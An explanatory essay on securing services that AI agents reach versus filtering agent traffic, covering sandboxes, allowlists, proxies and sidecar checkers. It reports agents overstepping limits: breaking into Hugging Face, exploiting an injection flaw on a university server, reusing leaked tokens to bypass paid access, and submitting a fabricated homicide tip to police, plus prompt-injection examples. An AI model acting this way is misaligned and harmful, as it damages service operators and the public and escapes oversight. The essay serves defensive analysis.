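# AI agents on the open internet: securing the services they reach or filtering their traffic

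## Agents, services and filters: the terms and the argument

An AI agent is a language model inside a software loop. The model produces text, and the software carries out any action the text calls for, such as running code or sending a web request, then returns the result to the model for its next step. Agents browse websites, install software and call online services, so requests to machines their developers do not control make up much of their work. One way to keep those requests from doing harm is to restrict and inspect them before they arrive. Another is to leave the traffic unrestricted and secure the receiving machines against anything an agent might send.

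The choice became pressing in 2026 because agents did damage on the live internet, whether they had reached it by accident or been given access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described unauthorised actions by Claude models that were online because of a misconfiguration, and by one that testers had deliberately connected. In July, OpenAI's own test agents broke into the AI-hosting platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) then warned that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities.

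Definitions of "agent" vary. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks on a user's behalf. In *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, Tang and Saadé (2026) draw a contrast with older automation that matters more for security. Trading bots and ad-buying platforms also acted online without a person operating them, but they worked towards fixed objectives with a bounded set of actions, and an observer could mostly list in advance what they might do and how they might fail. An agent picks its tools and intermediate steps as it goes, so nobody can list its requests in advance. This is as much a problem for a service designed for people or predictable scripts as it is for a filter that works from a list.

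### The path of a request

An agent might be asked to repair a program that needs a software library the machine lacks. The agent would then try to download the library from a package registry, a public service that stores such libraries.

The request starts as a line of text in which the model calls a tool, in this case with a command to install the library. The developer has its main influence here, because training shaped which commands the model is likely to produce, but training doesn't guarantee what any single command will be.

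The harness, the software around the model, then reads the line and acts on it. It also manages the model's instructions, memory and tools. Because every action passes through the harness, the Frontier Model Forum regards it as a natural place for monitoring and enforcement. The harness may come from the model's developer, a separate vendor or the deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to work). The user also has some control at this stage, by granting or withholding permissions.

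The command runs in a sandbox, a computing environment that isolates the agent's code. The deployer usually sets the sandbox's rules, or shares that task with the platform that supplies it. GitLab, which hosts software projects and runs coding agents on them, documents a typical arrangement. Its sandbox checks every request against an allowlist, a list of the only destinations the agent may contact. The owners of a customer's top-level group set the baseline, and individual projects can add destinations, so two sets of people inside one organisation control this stage. If the job lacks the privileges to create the sandbox, the agent runs anyway without the network rules, and a warning appears in the log. A newer setting makes such jobs fail instead, but an administrator has to turn it on.

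Many set-ups add a proxy, a program that receives each outgoing request and decides what to do with it. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a design in which the platform's code can log, change or cancel a request. It can also attach an access token after the request has left the sandbox, so the agent can use a credential without ever holding it. The design is useful only because the platform, not the agent, controls the proxy.

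The allowlist and the proxy are both traffic filters, meaning controls between agent and service that block, alter or pass requests, by rule or by judgement. Real systems tend to combine several filters. Before July 2026, OpenAI's research sandboxes fetched libraries from an internal mirror of the public registries, and some workloads could also read the web through a cache under central rules, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident. The mirror needed its own internet connection to download packages. An intermediary like this is both a filter and a service, and an agent that takes it over also gets its connection. GitLab makes the general point that every service on an allowlist adds to what an agent can reach, because an agent that hijacks the service can use its connections.

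After the proxy, the request crosses networks whose operators route data by address. They can block an address, but encryption usually hides the request's contents, so they have little basis for judging it.

The last term is the service, a program on the internet that answers requests. In this example, it is the registry. Its operator decides what a request must contain, whether the sender has to prove an identity, and what happens next. The operator normally knows nothing about the model, the harness, the sandbox or the instruction that started the process, and the agent's request looks like any other request for a library.

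### Which endpoint

In networking, an endpoint is the party at either end of an exchange, so the registry is an endpoint and, strictly speaking, so is the agent. Writers on agent security use the word for both. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) uses "endpoint" for a destination that a filter can block, and a page later for the agent itself. In the proposal to secure the endpoints and leave the traffic unfiltered, the endpoints are the receiving services.

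Security vendors use the word in yet another sense when they sell "endpoint security", which is software that monitors laptops, phones and servers for signs of attack. On the machine where an agent runs, this software protects the sending side. It does nothing for the registry unless the registry's operator also buys it, and even then it is only one part of making the registry's own code safe.

The ambiguity matters because it affects how the end-to-end argument applies. That argument, which Saltzer, Reed and Clark published in 1984, places a function at the endpoints of a network when only the endpoints can perform it completely and correctly. Tran and colleagues apply this test to the agent and conclude that the control has to sit outside it, in the network, because a manipulable agent cannot reliably block its own leaks. Applied to the service, the test favors placing the control at the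 endpoint, because whether a request will make the registry break its own rules depends on the registry's code and data, which no intermediary has in full. The two conclusions don't conflict, because preventing an agent from leaking secrets is a different job from protecting a service against attacks. An argument for doing the first in the network therefore doesn't support doing the second there.

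### Misaligned and compromised agents

A misaligned agent pursues aims its operator did not intend, without any outsider's influence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were misaligned. They were looking for solutions to their test tasks, and no attacker had directed them to break in. A compromised agent is one that an outsider has steered or taken over. Outsiders often do this by prompt injection, which means placing text where the agent will read it, worded so that the agent obeys it as an instruction. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions that direct the user's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker.

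The Forum puts the actions of both misaligned and compromised agents under one label, "misaligned agent actions". That is reasonable for a deployer, who wants to limit the damage whatever its cause, but it is less helpful for judging a plan to secure services. A misaligned agent is a danger to the service it reaches, and making the service more secure addresses that danger directly. With a compromised agent, the trouble starts with content that a website or mailbox delivered to the agent. The agent may then act through its user's genuine login, in which case even a mail server that no one can break into will still forward the messages.

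### Exploits and valid harmful requests

An exploit is an input that makes a service do something its specification forbids. A valid harmful request, by contrast, is one that the service's designers meant it to accept but that still causes harm.

Anthropic disclosed an example of each in October 2026, and Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives the details. In one evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool. It found a script on the server that would return any file a visitor asked for, and used it to copy files, including the script's own code. In that code it found an injection flaw, a place where a program treats incoming data as a command. The model exploited this flaw to run commands on the server and finish its calculations.

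Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a valid but harmful request to the Philadelphia police. While working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, it filled in a tip form about an unsolved homicide with an invented sighting of a suspect. It left the name and contact fields blank, which the form allowed. The form had no flaw to patch, because tip forms are meant to accept information from strangers. The department marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to its crime centre, so protection on the receiving side did limit the harm, but it did so by screening a well-formed message.

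It is sometimes unclear whether an agent has exploited a service. Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from the settings file that a local government's property map sends to browsers, then used them to query the map's server directly for public data that users normally pay for. The server recognised the tokens and answered. Whether this was an exploit depends on whether "only paying users may query the database" was a rule built into the system or just an assumption of the people who ran it. Specifications often don't cover such things, and a claim that a service is safe from exploits is only as informative as the specification it relies on.

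### The argument in four premises

Hardening a service means changing it so that fewer inputs can make it break its specification, and so that a break does less damage. The proposal to rely on hardening, and leave agents' traffic alone, can then take the form of an argument with four premises:

1. Capable agents need the open internet.
2. No traffic filter stops the harm and keeps the usefulness.
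3. Operators can harden services until exploits fail.
4. If exploits fail, the agents are harmless.

The conclusion is that the way to make agents safe on the open internet is to harden the services they reach.

Ordinary practice supports the premise that agents need live internet access. According to OpenAI, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran a cyber exercise with models from OpenAI and another laboratory, it switched on live internet access so that the agents could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. But Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports the company's view that live access isn't necessary for training or for most evaluation. It is harder for an agent to book travel or answer questions about today's news without live access, so the premise is best read as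 a claim about agents in use.

Defenders of the premise about filters have to show that every filter loose enough to let an agent do its work also lets serious harm through. Blocking all of an agent's traffic would stop the harm, but also the useful work. Tran and colleagues, who favour filtering, concede part of the premise. They accept that fixed rules can keep an agent away from unapproved destinations but cannot stop it from sending too much information to an approved one. They propose adding a judgement about context to the fixed rules, so the dispute becomes how good that judgement can be.

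The hardening premise has to hold for every service an agent could gain from attacking, because an agent with unfiltered traffic can try any service on the internet and use a weak one to attack others. That includes services whose operators have no security staff and don't know that agents are sending them requests. The premise is much easier to believe about a single well-funded service.

The harmlessness premise is the argument's largest step, though it looks almost like a truism. Given what "exploit" means, it amounts to the claim that no valid request does serious harm. The Philadelphia tip counts against the literal version, because a police department received fabricated evidence without any exploit. A defender of the premise can fairly answer that the harm was slight, but this changes the premise into a claim about how much harm valid requests can do. That claim needs evidence about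 services with more at stake than a tip line.

Only the premises about hardening and harmlessness support the conclusion. If operators can make exploits fail, and agents are harmless once exploits fail, then operators can make agents harmless. The other two claims, that agents need the open internet and that filters are too weak, count against the rival approach. If both are true, restricting agents' traffic is not a satisfactory answer. But it doesn't follow that hardening services is one, because both approaches could fail even though agents need the open internet.

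The independence holds in the other direction too. Even if filters work rather well, securing the services still suffices if the claims about hardening and harmlessness are true. There would then be two adequate options, and the choice between them would depend on cost and who has to pay.

Services that can be hardened may also not have been hardened yet. The argument applies only once that work is complete, and doesn't address the years before, when some exploits fail and others succeed. Engadget reports that OpenAI gave the state of "the security of internet infrastructure" as one of its reasons for training its most advanced models offline. A company could accept the whole argument and still keep its agents off the internet for now.

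### Who holds what

The writers closest to this argument do not hold all of it. Komaitis (2026), an internet-policy specialist, comes nearest in spirit in *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's 'Rogue' Agent Isn't Alignment*, written the day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the July incident. He calls it "the wrong lesson" to conclude that agents should have less access. In his view, the internet worked as its designers intended, and the agent took advantage of the interoperability that makes the network valuable. He wants the internet to become more trustworthy without becoming less open. He is a little too lenient on the receiving service, since by his own account the agent got in through a vulnerability, and a service with a vulnerability has failed even if every protocol around it worked.

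Komaitis asks for more than the removal of vulnerabilities, though. Today's protocols can establish who is connecting, but he wants services to be able to check what is acting and whether it is staying within its delegated authority. Delegated authority is the limited permission that a person or organisation has given an agent, in a form a service can check. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, develop the idea into an "authority layer", which would establish on whose behalf an agent acts, what it may do and for how long, and would make all of this authority revocable. They see pieces of such a layer in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, in the Agent2Agent protocol for communication between agents, and in proposals before the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. This programme makes sense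 only if the harmlessness premise is false, because if agents could do no harm once exploits failed, services would have no safety reason to ask about their authority.

A September 2026 column in the Indian newspaper Mint, by a partner at the law firm Trilegal, argues most directly for securing the systems that agents reach. It gives three reasons: developers cannot foresee every circumstance in which a model will act; anyone can strip the guardrails from an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, with a few hours of further training; and even responsible deployers sometimes lower their safeguards. Controls on the sending side therefore protect a service only against senders who have them. That seems right, and it is a reason to harden services whatever else anyone does. The argument does not depend on what agents need or on how well a filter works where someone has installed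 one. As an example to follow, the column cites Hugging Face's repairs after the attack, which included cutting off its programs' access to the credentials of the machines they ran on.

The Mint column would still restrict traffic, by requiring agents to identify themselves and admitting only those whose origin the service has reason to trust, much as India's UPI Circle lets a customer delegate payments to a trusted person within set limits. In effect, this moves the filter from where traffic leaves the agent to where it reaches the service. The columnist also expects developers to keep working on alignment.

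Tran and colleagues take the opposing view, that "the network is the natural place" to enforce control, through a program beside each agent that allows, edits or refuses each request. Their argument against leaving the agent in charge of its own conduct is strong. It is weaker as a reply to hardening services, because their main concern is an organisation's private data leaking out, and they concede that their controls cannot govern what an outside service does once data has left the organisation. They recommend complementing these controls with trusted external services or further safeguards.

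*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) takes a middle position. It calls for shared systems outside the agents that would attribute actions to particular agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harmful actions. These systems would be as basic to agents as HTTPS is to the web. Because the plan includes remedies, it assumes that some harm will get past both the filters and the services.

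The leading developers have chosen confinement for their own research, which means keeping a program from affecting or informing anything outside a set boundary. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) quotes OpenAI's requirement that the boundary hold even under "sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026) carries a statement from OpenAI that its models train on what it calls an offline world of cached pages. Anthropic has restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable, as The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher,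 had questioned whether the safety gains would justify the operational burden if only one company disconnected its data centres. These restrictions apply to training and testing. Products such as OpenAI's Dots, agents that browse the web and operate apps for their users, still need live access.

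## Do capable agents need the open internet?

Capable agents don't seem to need the open internet for most coding work. The case for open access is stronger for work that depends on current information, and strongest for transactions with services that nobody could have listed in advance. There are also several levels of access between none and full, and one of those may be enough for an agent.

### Five grades of access

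An agent with no access has only its model's memory and the files on its machine. With a stored copy of the web, it can also search and read saved pages, but its requests never reach the live sites. An allowlist lets it reach only named destinations. Read-only access lets it fetch any page but submit nothing. Full access lets it send any request to any service.

| Grade | Coding with new packages | Research | Purchases | Work across a company's online tools |
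|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only packages already on the machine | Only from memory and supplied files | No | No |
| Stored copy | Only packages already on the machine or in the copy | Yes, up to the copy's date | No | No |
| Allowlist | Yes, if the registry is on the list | Only on listed sites | Only at listed shops | Yes, if every tool is on the list |
| Reading only | Mostly | Yes, on public pages | Comparing prices, but not ordering | Looking up records, but not changing them |
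| Full | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An allowlist limits where a request may go, and a read-only rule limits what it may do there, so a developer can combine the two. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the documentation for cloud tasks in its coding agent Codex, describes how a user can list permitted domains and also restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the web's methods for fetching a page or information about it. These methods correspond only loosely to reading, though. Git, the standard tool for managing versions of code, sends a POST request even when it only downloads a repository over the web.

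Reading a page as text is also more limited than using it. *Web$hell* (2026), a study of how agents access the web, points out that text extraction can discard the structure an agent needs to operate buttons and input fields. The agent can still follow links but can't use those controls. An agent that only needs to read a timetable may therefore be unable to reach it if it appears only after the visitor picks a date.

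An allowlist works well for agents that work across a company's tools, because the company knows which tools it uses. The best argument for full access is that it allows connections nobody planned. Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that large platforms have commercial reasons not to offer interfaces that let other programs exchange data. An agent can get around this by using the website as a person would, so a user could move data between two services whose owners never connected them. An allowlist written in advance would exclude many of these uses.

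Marro and Torr cite scores on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, as evidence that agents are capable. The scores rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people. But WebArena runs on reproducible test sites, not the live web. The scores show that agents can operate websites, but not how many useful tasks require the open internet. Marro and Torr also acknowledge that many services' terms prohibit automated access, so services may not welcome some of the uses they have in mind, even when those uses do no damage.

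### What coding agents get by default

Developers of coding agents mostly restrict internet access by default. In a Codex cloud task, setup scripts first install what the project needs, with full internet access. The agent then runs with the network off. A user who turns it on can start from an empty allowlist, a preset list of about 70 domains for common dependencies, or unrestricted access. OpenAI also keeps the network off in the default sandbox mode when Codex runs on the user's own machine.

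Claude Code's cloud sessions use an allowlist by default. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* lists four levels of network access: None, Trusted, Full and Custom. The default, Trusted, allows access to package registries, the code-hosting site GitHub and cloud providers' software kits. Sessions can reach more than these levels suggest, because GitHub operations go through a separate proxy at every level, and connectors to outside tools send their traffic through Anthropic's servers and so need no entry on the list.

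GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) announced similar controls. Copilot had limited access by default, and users could add destinations, drop GitHub's recommended allowlist or turn the firewall off. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the code change it proposes, so the reviewer can see what the agent failed to reach. GitHub's documentation still describes a firewall with a recommended allowlist as the default.

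Sandbox vendors have made similar choices. Docker's *Policies* describes agent sandboxes that block outbound web traffic unless a rule allows it. The "Balanced" policy allows access to package managers, code hosts and common cloud services. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes the NemoClaw sandbox, which also blocks all outbound traffic by default but prompts the operator to approve or refuse the request when an agent tries to reach an unlisted destination.

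These defaults are good evidence that a coding agent can be a useful product without the open internet. They are weaker evidence that it loses nothing, because OpenAI gives security reasons for its choice, including prompt injection, leaked code and malicious downloads. Codex, Claude Code, Copilot and Docker all let a user remove the restriction, presumably because some tasks need wider access. The defaults are also weak evidence about other kinds of agent. A browser limited to package registries would be useless, and according to Marro and Torr, every major frontier laboratory produced a web agent or agent browser within 18 months.

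### How far 99% coverage goes

Even a generous allowlist can stop a long task. Suppose the list covers a share *p* of the requests that a kind of task makes, and one such task makes *n* independent requests, all of which have to succeed. The chance that the task finishes is *pⁿ*. With 30 requests, that chance is about 74% at 99% coverage and 21% at 95% coverage. For 90% of these 30-request tasks to finish, the list would have to cover about 99.65% of requests. At 99% coverage, a task of 300 requests finishes only 5% of the time.

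This result depends heavily on the assumption that requests are independent. An agent that installs a package may send dozens of requests to the same registry, which all pass or all fail. If all 30 requests in a task go to one site, and each still has a 1% chance of falling outside the list, the task finishes 99% of the time. If no task has more than one blocked request, the figure is 70%. The independent case, at 74%, is therefore close to the worst possible result for 99% coverage. At 95% coverage the possible range is much wider, from 0% to 95%.

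The average also doesn't show how failures are distributed among users. A list might cover 99% of all users' requests but almost nothing needed by a chemist who relies on an obscure database. That chemist would finish almost no tasks, even though most users would finish nearly all of theirs.

The formula is also too pessimistic because it treats every blocked request as fatal. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark of software documentation, reports on 683 offline runs from items where no agent had produced an acceptable change. Agents made blocked requests in 73 of these runs. In 63 of the 73, the agent could have written a correct change without the network, since it was mostly trying to install dependencies or run formatting checks. In the other 10, or 1.5% of all the runs, the agent sought outside evidence that it needed for a correct answer. Documentation is a favourable case, because most of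 what the agent needs is in the code it already has, but the result suggests that agents ask for more access than they need.

With an approval system like NVIDIA's, a blocked request causes a delay instead of a failure. A 30-request task would interrupt the operator 0.3 times on average at 99% coverage, and 1.5 times at 95%. That may be tolerable for someone sitting at the screen, but not for someone who left the agent to work overnight.

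### The same model with and without the web

Researchers could directly test whether capable agents need the open internet by giving the same model the same tasks with and without access. Few such comparisons exist, and most of them test question answering, not the longer jobs people use agents for.

Internet access helps most with questions about recent facts. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared the same chatbots with and without search on news questions about the United States and Canada over 14 days. They answered 89–97% correctly with search and 51–61% without it. Grok 4 made 0.8 errors a day with search and 12.2 without. The questions covered events after the models' training, so the gap measures the value of access when the answer is new. It would be much smaller for an average day's work.

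Search can also help with older material that a small model doesn't know. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), search raised GPT-5.4 Mini's score on questions about the rules for shipping dangerous goods from 32.2% to 81.9%, at 45 times the cost. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only 5.6 percentage points on one section of the test, and its cost rose 538-fold. But a shipping code changes slowly, so a current copy on the agent's machine might have helped as much as the live web.

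Internet access sometimes makes a model's answers worse. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) tested models on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. Through the API, accuracy fell from 88.5% without search to 80.6% with it. Through the chat window, it fell from 85.9% to 84.4%. Perhaps the retrieved pages led models away from correct answers they would have given without search.

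There is even less evidence on whether agents benefit from going beyond reading to full access. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday requests such as choosing a product or planning a trip. On a subset of 25 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex passed eight (32%) with search alone and eight with full use of a computer. A sample this small can't rule out a moderate difference. The extra access also had little chance to help, because the tasks require recommendations, plans and documents, which an agent can produce without buying or booking anything.

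Coding agents are hard to compare with and without web access because many test tasks come from public projects whose solutions are online. In an earlier pilot of *DoGBench* with web access, 26 of 85 runs retrieved the published answer. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), agents built on DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 trials with web access. They passed 96% of the scored trials in which they fetched the fix, compared with 71% of those in which they never used the network. The difference mostly reflects copying, and the researchers discarded the results. Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 trials, so the size of the distortion also depends on the model.

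Researchers often take agents offline for this reason, but full isolation also has drawbacks. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), the team wanted agents to install packages without finding the public test data, so they disabled the search tool and told the agents not to use the internet. They conceded that blocking access in the sandbox would have been more robust. An allowlist limited to package registries would probably have met both needs.

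The best evidence on long jobs comes from *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Agents could search a stored copy of the web but had no other network access and couldn't download packages. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 54.6% on a scale where 0% is the starting solution and 100% is an estimate of what is attainable. So an agent can do hours of difficult engineering without sending any requests to the live internet. However, the tasks were designed to be possible with the tools provided, and the score doesn't measure how much live access would have added. Neither does the paper's comparison of five models with search on and off, because the search covered only the stored copy.

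### A weaker model with more access

If restricting internet access makes a model less capable, a developer might prefer to use a slightly weaker model with more access. A commenter argued for this under Jacob Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong by a researcher who worked at the company. The commenter wanted as much capability as possible for a given risk of catastrophe. They argued that keeping a model offline adds a little safety, because the model has a harder time affecting the world, but makes it much less useful. In their view, a slightly weaker model with more freedom to act could do the same work at less risk, and the trade-off gets worse as confinement gets stricter.

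Another participant in the discussion feared that strong but confined models would create a false sense of security. An AI capable enough to be dangerous with internet access would probably be dangerous without it, and safety would depend on the confinement never failing.

In the dangerous-goods study, small models with search came close to large models without it. This lends some support to the idea that access can replace capability when the task is looking up rules. Nobody has shown that search makes up for a weaker model on a ten-hour engineering task, where the hard part is deciding what to build and test.

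The trade also may not reduce risk. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police an invented sighting using only an ordinary web form. The attack on Hugging Face took much more skill. Two incidents can't settle the matter, but they fit a pattern in which weaker models with open access do less harm per incident but have more opportunities to cause it. The argument also works better for misaligned agents than for compromised ones, because an outsider who takes over a weak agent gains whatever access it has, and a weaker model may be easier to take over.

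One reply in the thread said that a model can be more capable in some areas than in others. A developer might want a model that knows its task very well but little about the wider world, and confinement is partly a way to control what the model knows. This is a fair objection to framing the choice as one between a strong offline model and a weak online one. But a network block can't produce such a specialist today, because current models learn from enormous amounts of web text before anyone gives them a task, and disconnecting them afterwards doesn't remove that knowledge. The developer would have to control the training data as well.

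Some earlier pessimists thought confinement might work but doubted that anyone would use it. In their view, developers could have combined many independent safeguards, and even a very capable system would have struggled to anticipate them all. Then Microsoft put a model with live web access into its Bing search engine, and free software let anyone connect a model to online tools. To these pessimists, competition seemed certain to make immediate internet access the norm.

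That prediction came true for consumer products. It was less accurate for coding agents, whose developers chose restrictive defaults despite fierce competition, and for research. OpenAI moved its research training offline and in September 2026 paused work involving tools for its most capable models, though it did so after agents had done damage on the live internet. Developers did connect their models first, as the pessimists expected, but the pessimists were wrong to assume that none would later restrict access.

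### Stored copies and split tasks

A stored copy of web pages lets an agent read widely without contacting any outside service. *DeepResearchGym* (2025), a test environment for research agents, includes a web crawl from late 2024 with over 180 million documents. They are all in English, so the collection would be a poor basis for work on a subject such as Greek tax law.

Copies also go out of date. Huang and colleagues repeatedly judged a fixed set of agent outputs against the live versions of the pages the agents had cited. The average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30, because prices, availability and other details on the web had changed. An agent using a month-old copy would start with similarly outdated information, at least for everyday requests like these. Daily updates would remove much of the problem, but an agent would still need the live site to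 reserve and buy a seat on a flight.

The evidence conflicts on whether agents can be trained well on stored web data. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found that small research agents trained on static or simulated web data consistently did worse than those trained on the live web. However, the agents came from different projects and differed in many other ways. *OffSeeker* (2026) reports strong results on six research benchmarks from an agent trained entirely offline. This result makes OpenAI's claim that training doesn't need the live internet plausible, although both papers' results come from models far smaller than OpenAI's.

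An agent can keep a live connection if its task is split so that the stage using the network never sees the text most likely to corrupt the agent. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) calls network access "essential but dangerous". The danger it addresses arises when one process can do all three of the following: read private data, communicate with the outside and take in untrusted text. Its sandbox divides a task into stages, each with its own permissions, and the stage that reads untrusted text has no network access. Data passes between stages only through an explicit channel. The operating system enforces the separation, so it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

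This works well when the order of steps is known. An agent can download a project's dependencies with the network on, then run its tests with the network off. Codex similarly separates setup from the agent's own work. Wang and Zheng report that their sandbox adds about 5 milliseconds to the start of each command, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. They did not measure how many tasks agents still complete when the work is divided this way, and they acknowledge that a legitimate step often needs all three abilities at once.

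Open-ended research is one such case. The agent reads a page and chooses which link to follow, so the stage without network access has to pass the next destination to the networked stage. If it can pass any address, an attacker who has planted text on the page can influence the choice, and the separation loses much of its value. A developer could restrict the message to, for example, the number of a link on an approved list. That would be safer, but it would return the agent to an allowlist, which excludes the unexpected sources that made open access worth having.

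## What filtering an agent's traffic can guarantee

A traffic filter can guarantee which machines an agent contacts directly. If the permitted requests are simple enough, it can also cap how much information the agent sends out in them. It can't guarantee that a permitted request is harmless, because that depends on what the receiving service does with it. So the premise that no filter can stop the harm and keep the agent useful is true only for some harms and jobs.

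### What each kind of filter has to go on

Suppose an agent is booking a restaurant table for someone who has a nut allergy and takes medication for depression. The agent has read the person's medical notes and writes both facts in the booking form's comment box. The restaurant needs to know about the allergy but should not be told about the medication.

A destination allowlist lets the connection through because the booking service's address is on its list. It doesn't examine the comment. Several services can also share an address, so Wang and Zheng call address rules necessary but not sufficient. Their sandbox looks up each permitted hostname once, at the start, and makes the program use that result for the whole run, so changing the hostname's DNS record later can't redirect the agent. It also excludes wildcard entries, such as "any site under this domain", because every entry has to correspond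 to a destination that the sandbox can check.

A filter on request type reads the request's headers, which give the method, the host and the path to the page. The deployer could permit submissions to the booking form and nothing else on the site. That would stop the agent from posting a review or changing the account's payment details, but it would still let the booking through, including its comment.

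Encryption normally hides the headers and the content. To read them, the filter has to accept the agent's encrypted connection in the service's place and open another to the service. The agent's software will allow this only if it trusts a certificate that the sandbox supplies. Wang and Zheng make this inspection optional, but without it their sandbox can apply only destination rules to encrypted traffic. Inspection also gives the filter every password and private message in readable form, which makes the filter worth attacking.

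A content filter can search the comment box once it has the decrypted text. This works well for anything with a fixed form, such as a card number or a known access key, but medical facts don't have one. A list of forbidden words broad enough to catch the medication might well block the allergy too, which is the one fact the restaurant needs.

A filter that uses a language model can take the purpose of the request into account, keep the allergy and delete the medication. Tran and colleagues base such judgements on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. Sending a restaurant-booking service medical details that belong in a health application is a violation. However, a model's judgement can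 be wrong, and can differ between two requests that a person would treat alike.

### Keeping the filter out of the agent's reach

Filtering doesn't help if the agent can go around the filter or change its settings. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) argues that software should treat the model as an operating system treats a user, as an untrusted party whose every action has to pass through something outside it. Written security instructions don't meet this standard because they work only through the model, so text it reads later can override them.

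Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, four popular agents that people run on their own machines and extend with third-party add-ons. Several protections failed even against an attacker with modest abilities. All four agents enforced their file-access rules at the same privilege level at which they processed input, so the code enforcing the rules had no more privileges than the code it was supposed to restrict. OpenClaw alone had accumulated over 100 published vulnerabilities since its release in November 2025, five of them critical. A filter that runs inside such an agent is only as secure as the agent itself. But the researchers believe that established operating-system techniques can fix many of these flaws, so their results count more against how these agents were built than against filtering.

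NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that controls work better in the operating system than in the agent's application. The application can inspect a command before it runs but can't control any programs the command then starts, whereas operating-system rules cover all of them. NVIDIA's security testers list three mandatory controls: blocking connections to arbitrary sites, blocking file writes outside the agent's workspace, and blocking changes to configuration files. The third matters for filtering because some coding tools keep their allowlists in the project's own files. NVIDIA would not let an agent edit such files even when the user approves.

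### A checker beside each agent

Tran and colleagues combine fixed rules with contextual judgement and put both outside the agent. Their design gives each agent a "sidecar", a separate program that handles everything the agent tries to do beyond producing text. Administrators write the policies in a control plane, a management system that the agents can't reach. The control plane sends the policies to the sidecars but isn't involved in individual decisions.

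When an agent calls a tool, reads a file, messages another agent or contacts an outside service, a gateway in the sidecar intercepts the action. A classifier then sorts it by type, sensitivity and risk. Clear cases go to an engine that applies fixed rules, such as permissions, network restrictions and rate limits. Cases that depend on context go to another engine, which gathers the user's intent, the current task, the agent's role and recent actions, and the sensitivity of the data. That engine can allow the action, refuse it, edit it or refer it to a person. The gateway carries out the decision, and the sidecar records it for audit.

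If the deployer sets this up correctly, the agent can't skip the check, but the check can still give the wrong answer. Tran and colleagues reject defences that rely on the agent's own reasoning, because a language model is unpredictable and open to manipulation. Yet their control plane specifies "approved models for semantic evaluation", so their design also allows a model to make the contextual judgement. Keeping the checker separate from the agent helps, because an attacker who corrupts the agent doesn't automatically corrupt the checker. But the checker relies partly on context from the agent, and Tran and colleagues admit that an attacker could manipulate this context to get a harmful action approved.

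When an agent registers, it declares its own role and trust level, and the control plane derives its permissions from that declaration. In a design that treats the agent as untrusted, the deployer should provide this information.

Tran and colleagues describe all of this as a reference design to motivate research. They report no implementation or trial, so there are no results on how often the contextual engine would be wrong, how much delay it would add or how many tasks would fail because of it. They also concede that fixed rules suit a known set of agents with predictable workflows, while real agents create sub-agents and start using new tools as they work.

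### Earlier networks that refused by default

The fixed-rule half of the design has better support, because researchers built similar systems for ordinary computers twenty years ago. In those systems too, a machine can reach nothing until somebody grants permission.

In *Off by Default!* (2005), Ballani, Chawathe and colleagues proposed that every machine on the internet tell the network which traffic it wants, and that routers drop everything else. They tested the idea only in simulation and called the results an initial sanity check.

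*SANE* (Casado, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2006) applied it to a single organisation. A computer on the network could at first contact only a central controller. After logging in, a user could ask the controller for access to, say, a file server and receive a capability, an encrypted description of the route to that server. Every switch on the route checked the capability before passing data on. Capabilities expired, and the controller could revoke them. The team built a prototype and argued that the design would scale to tens of thousands of machines.

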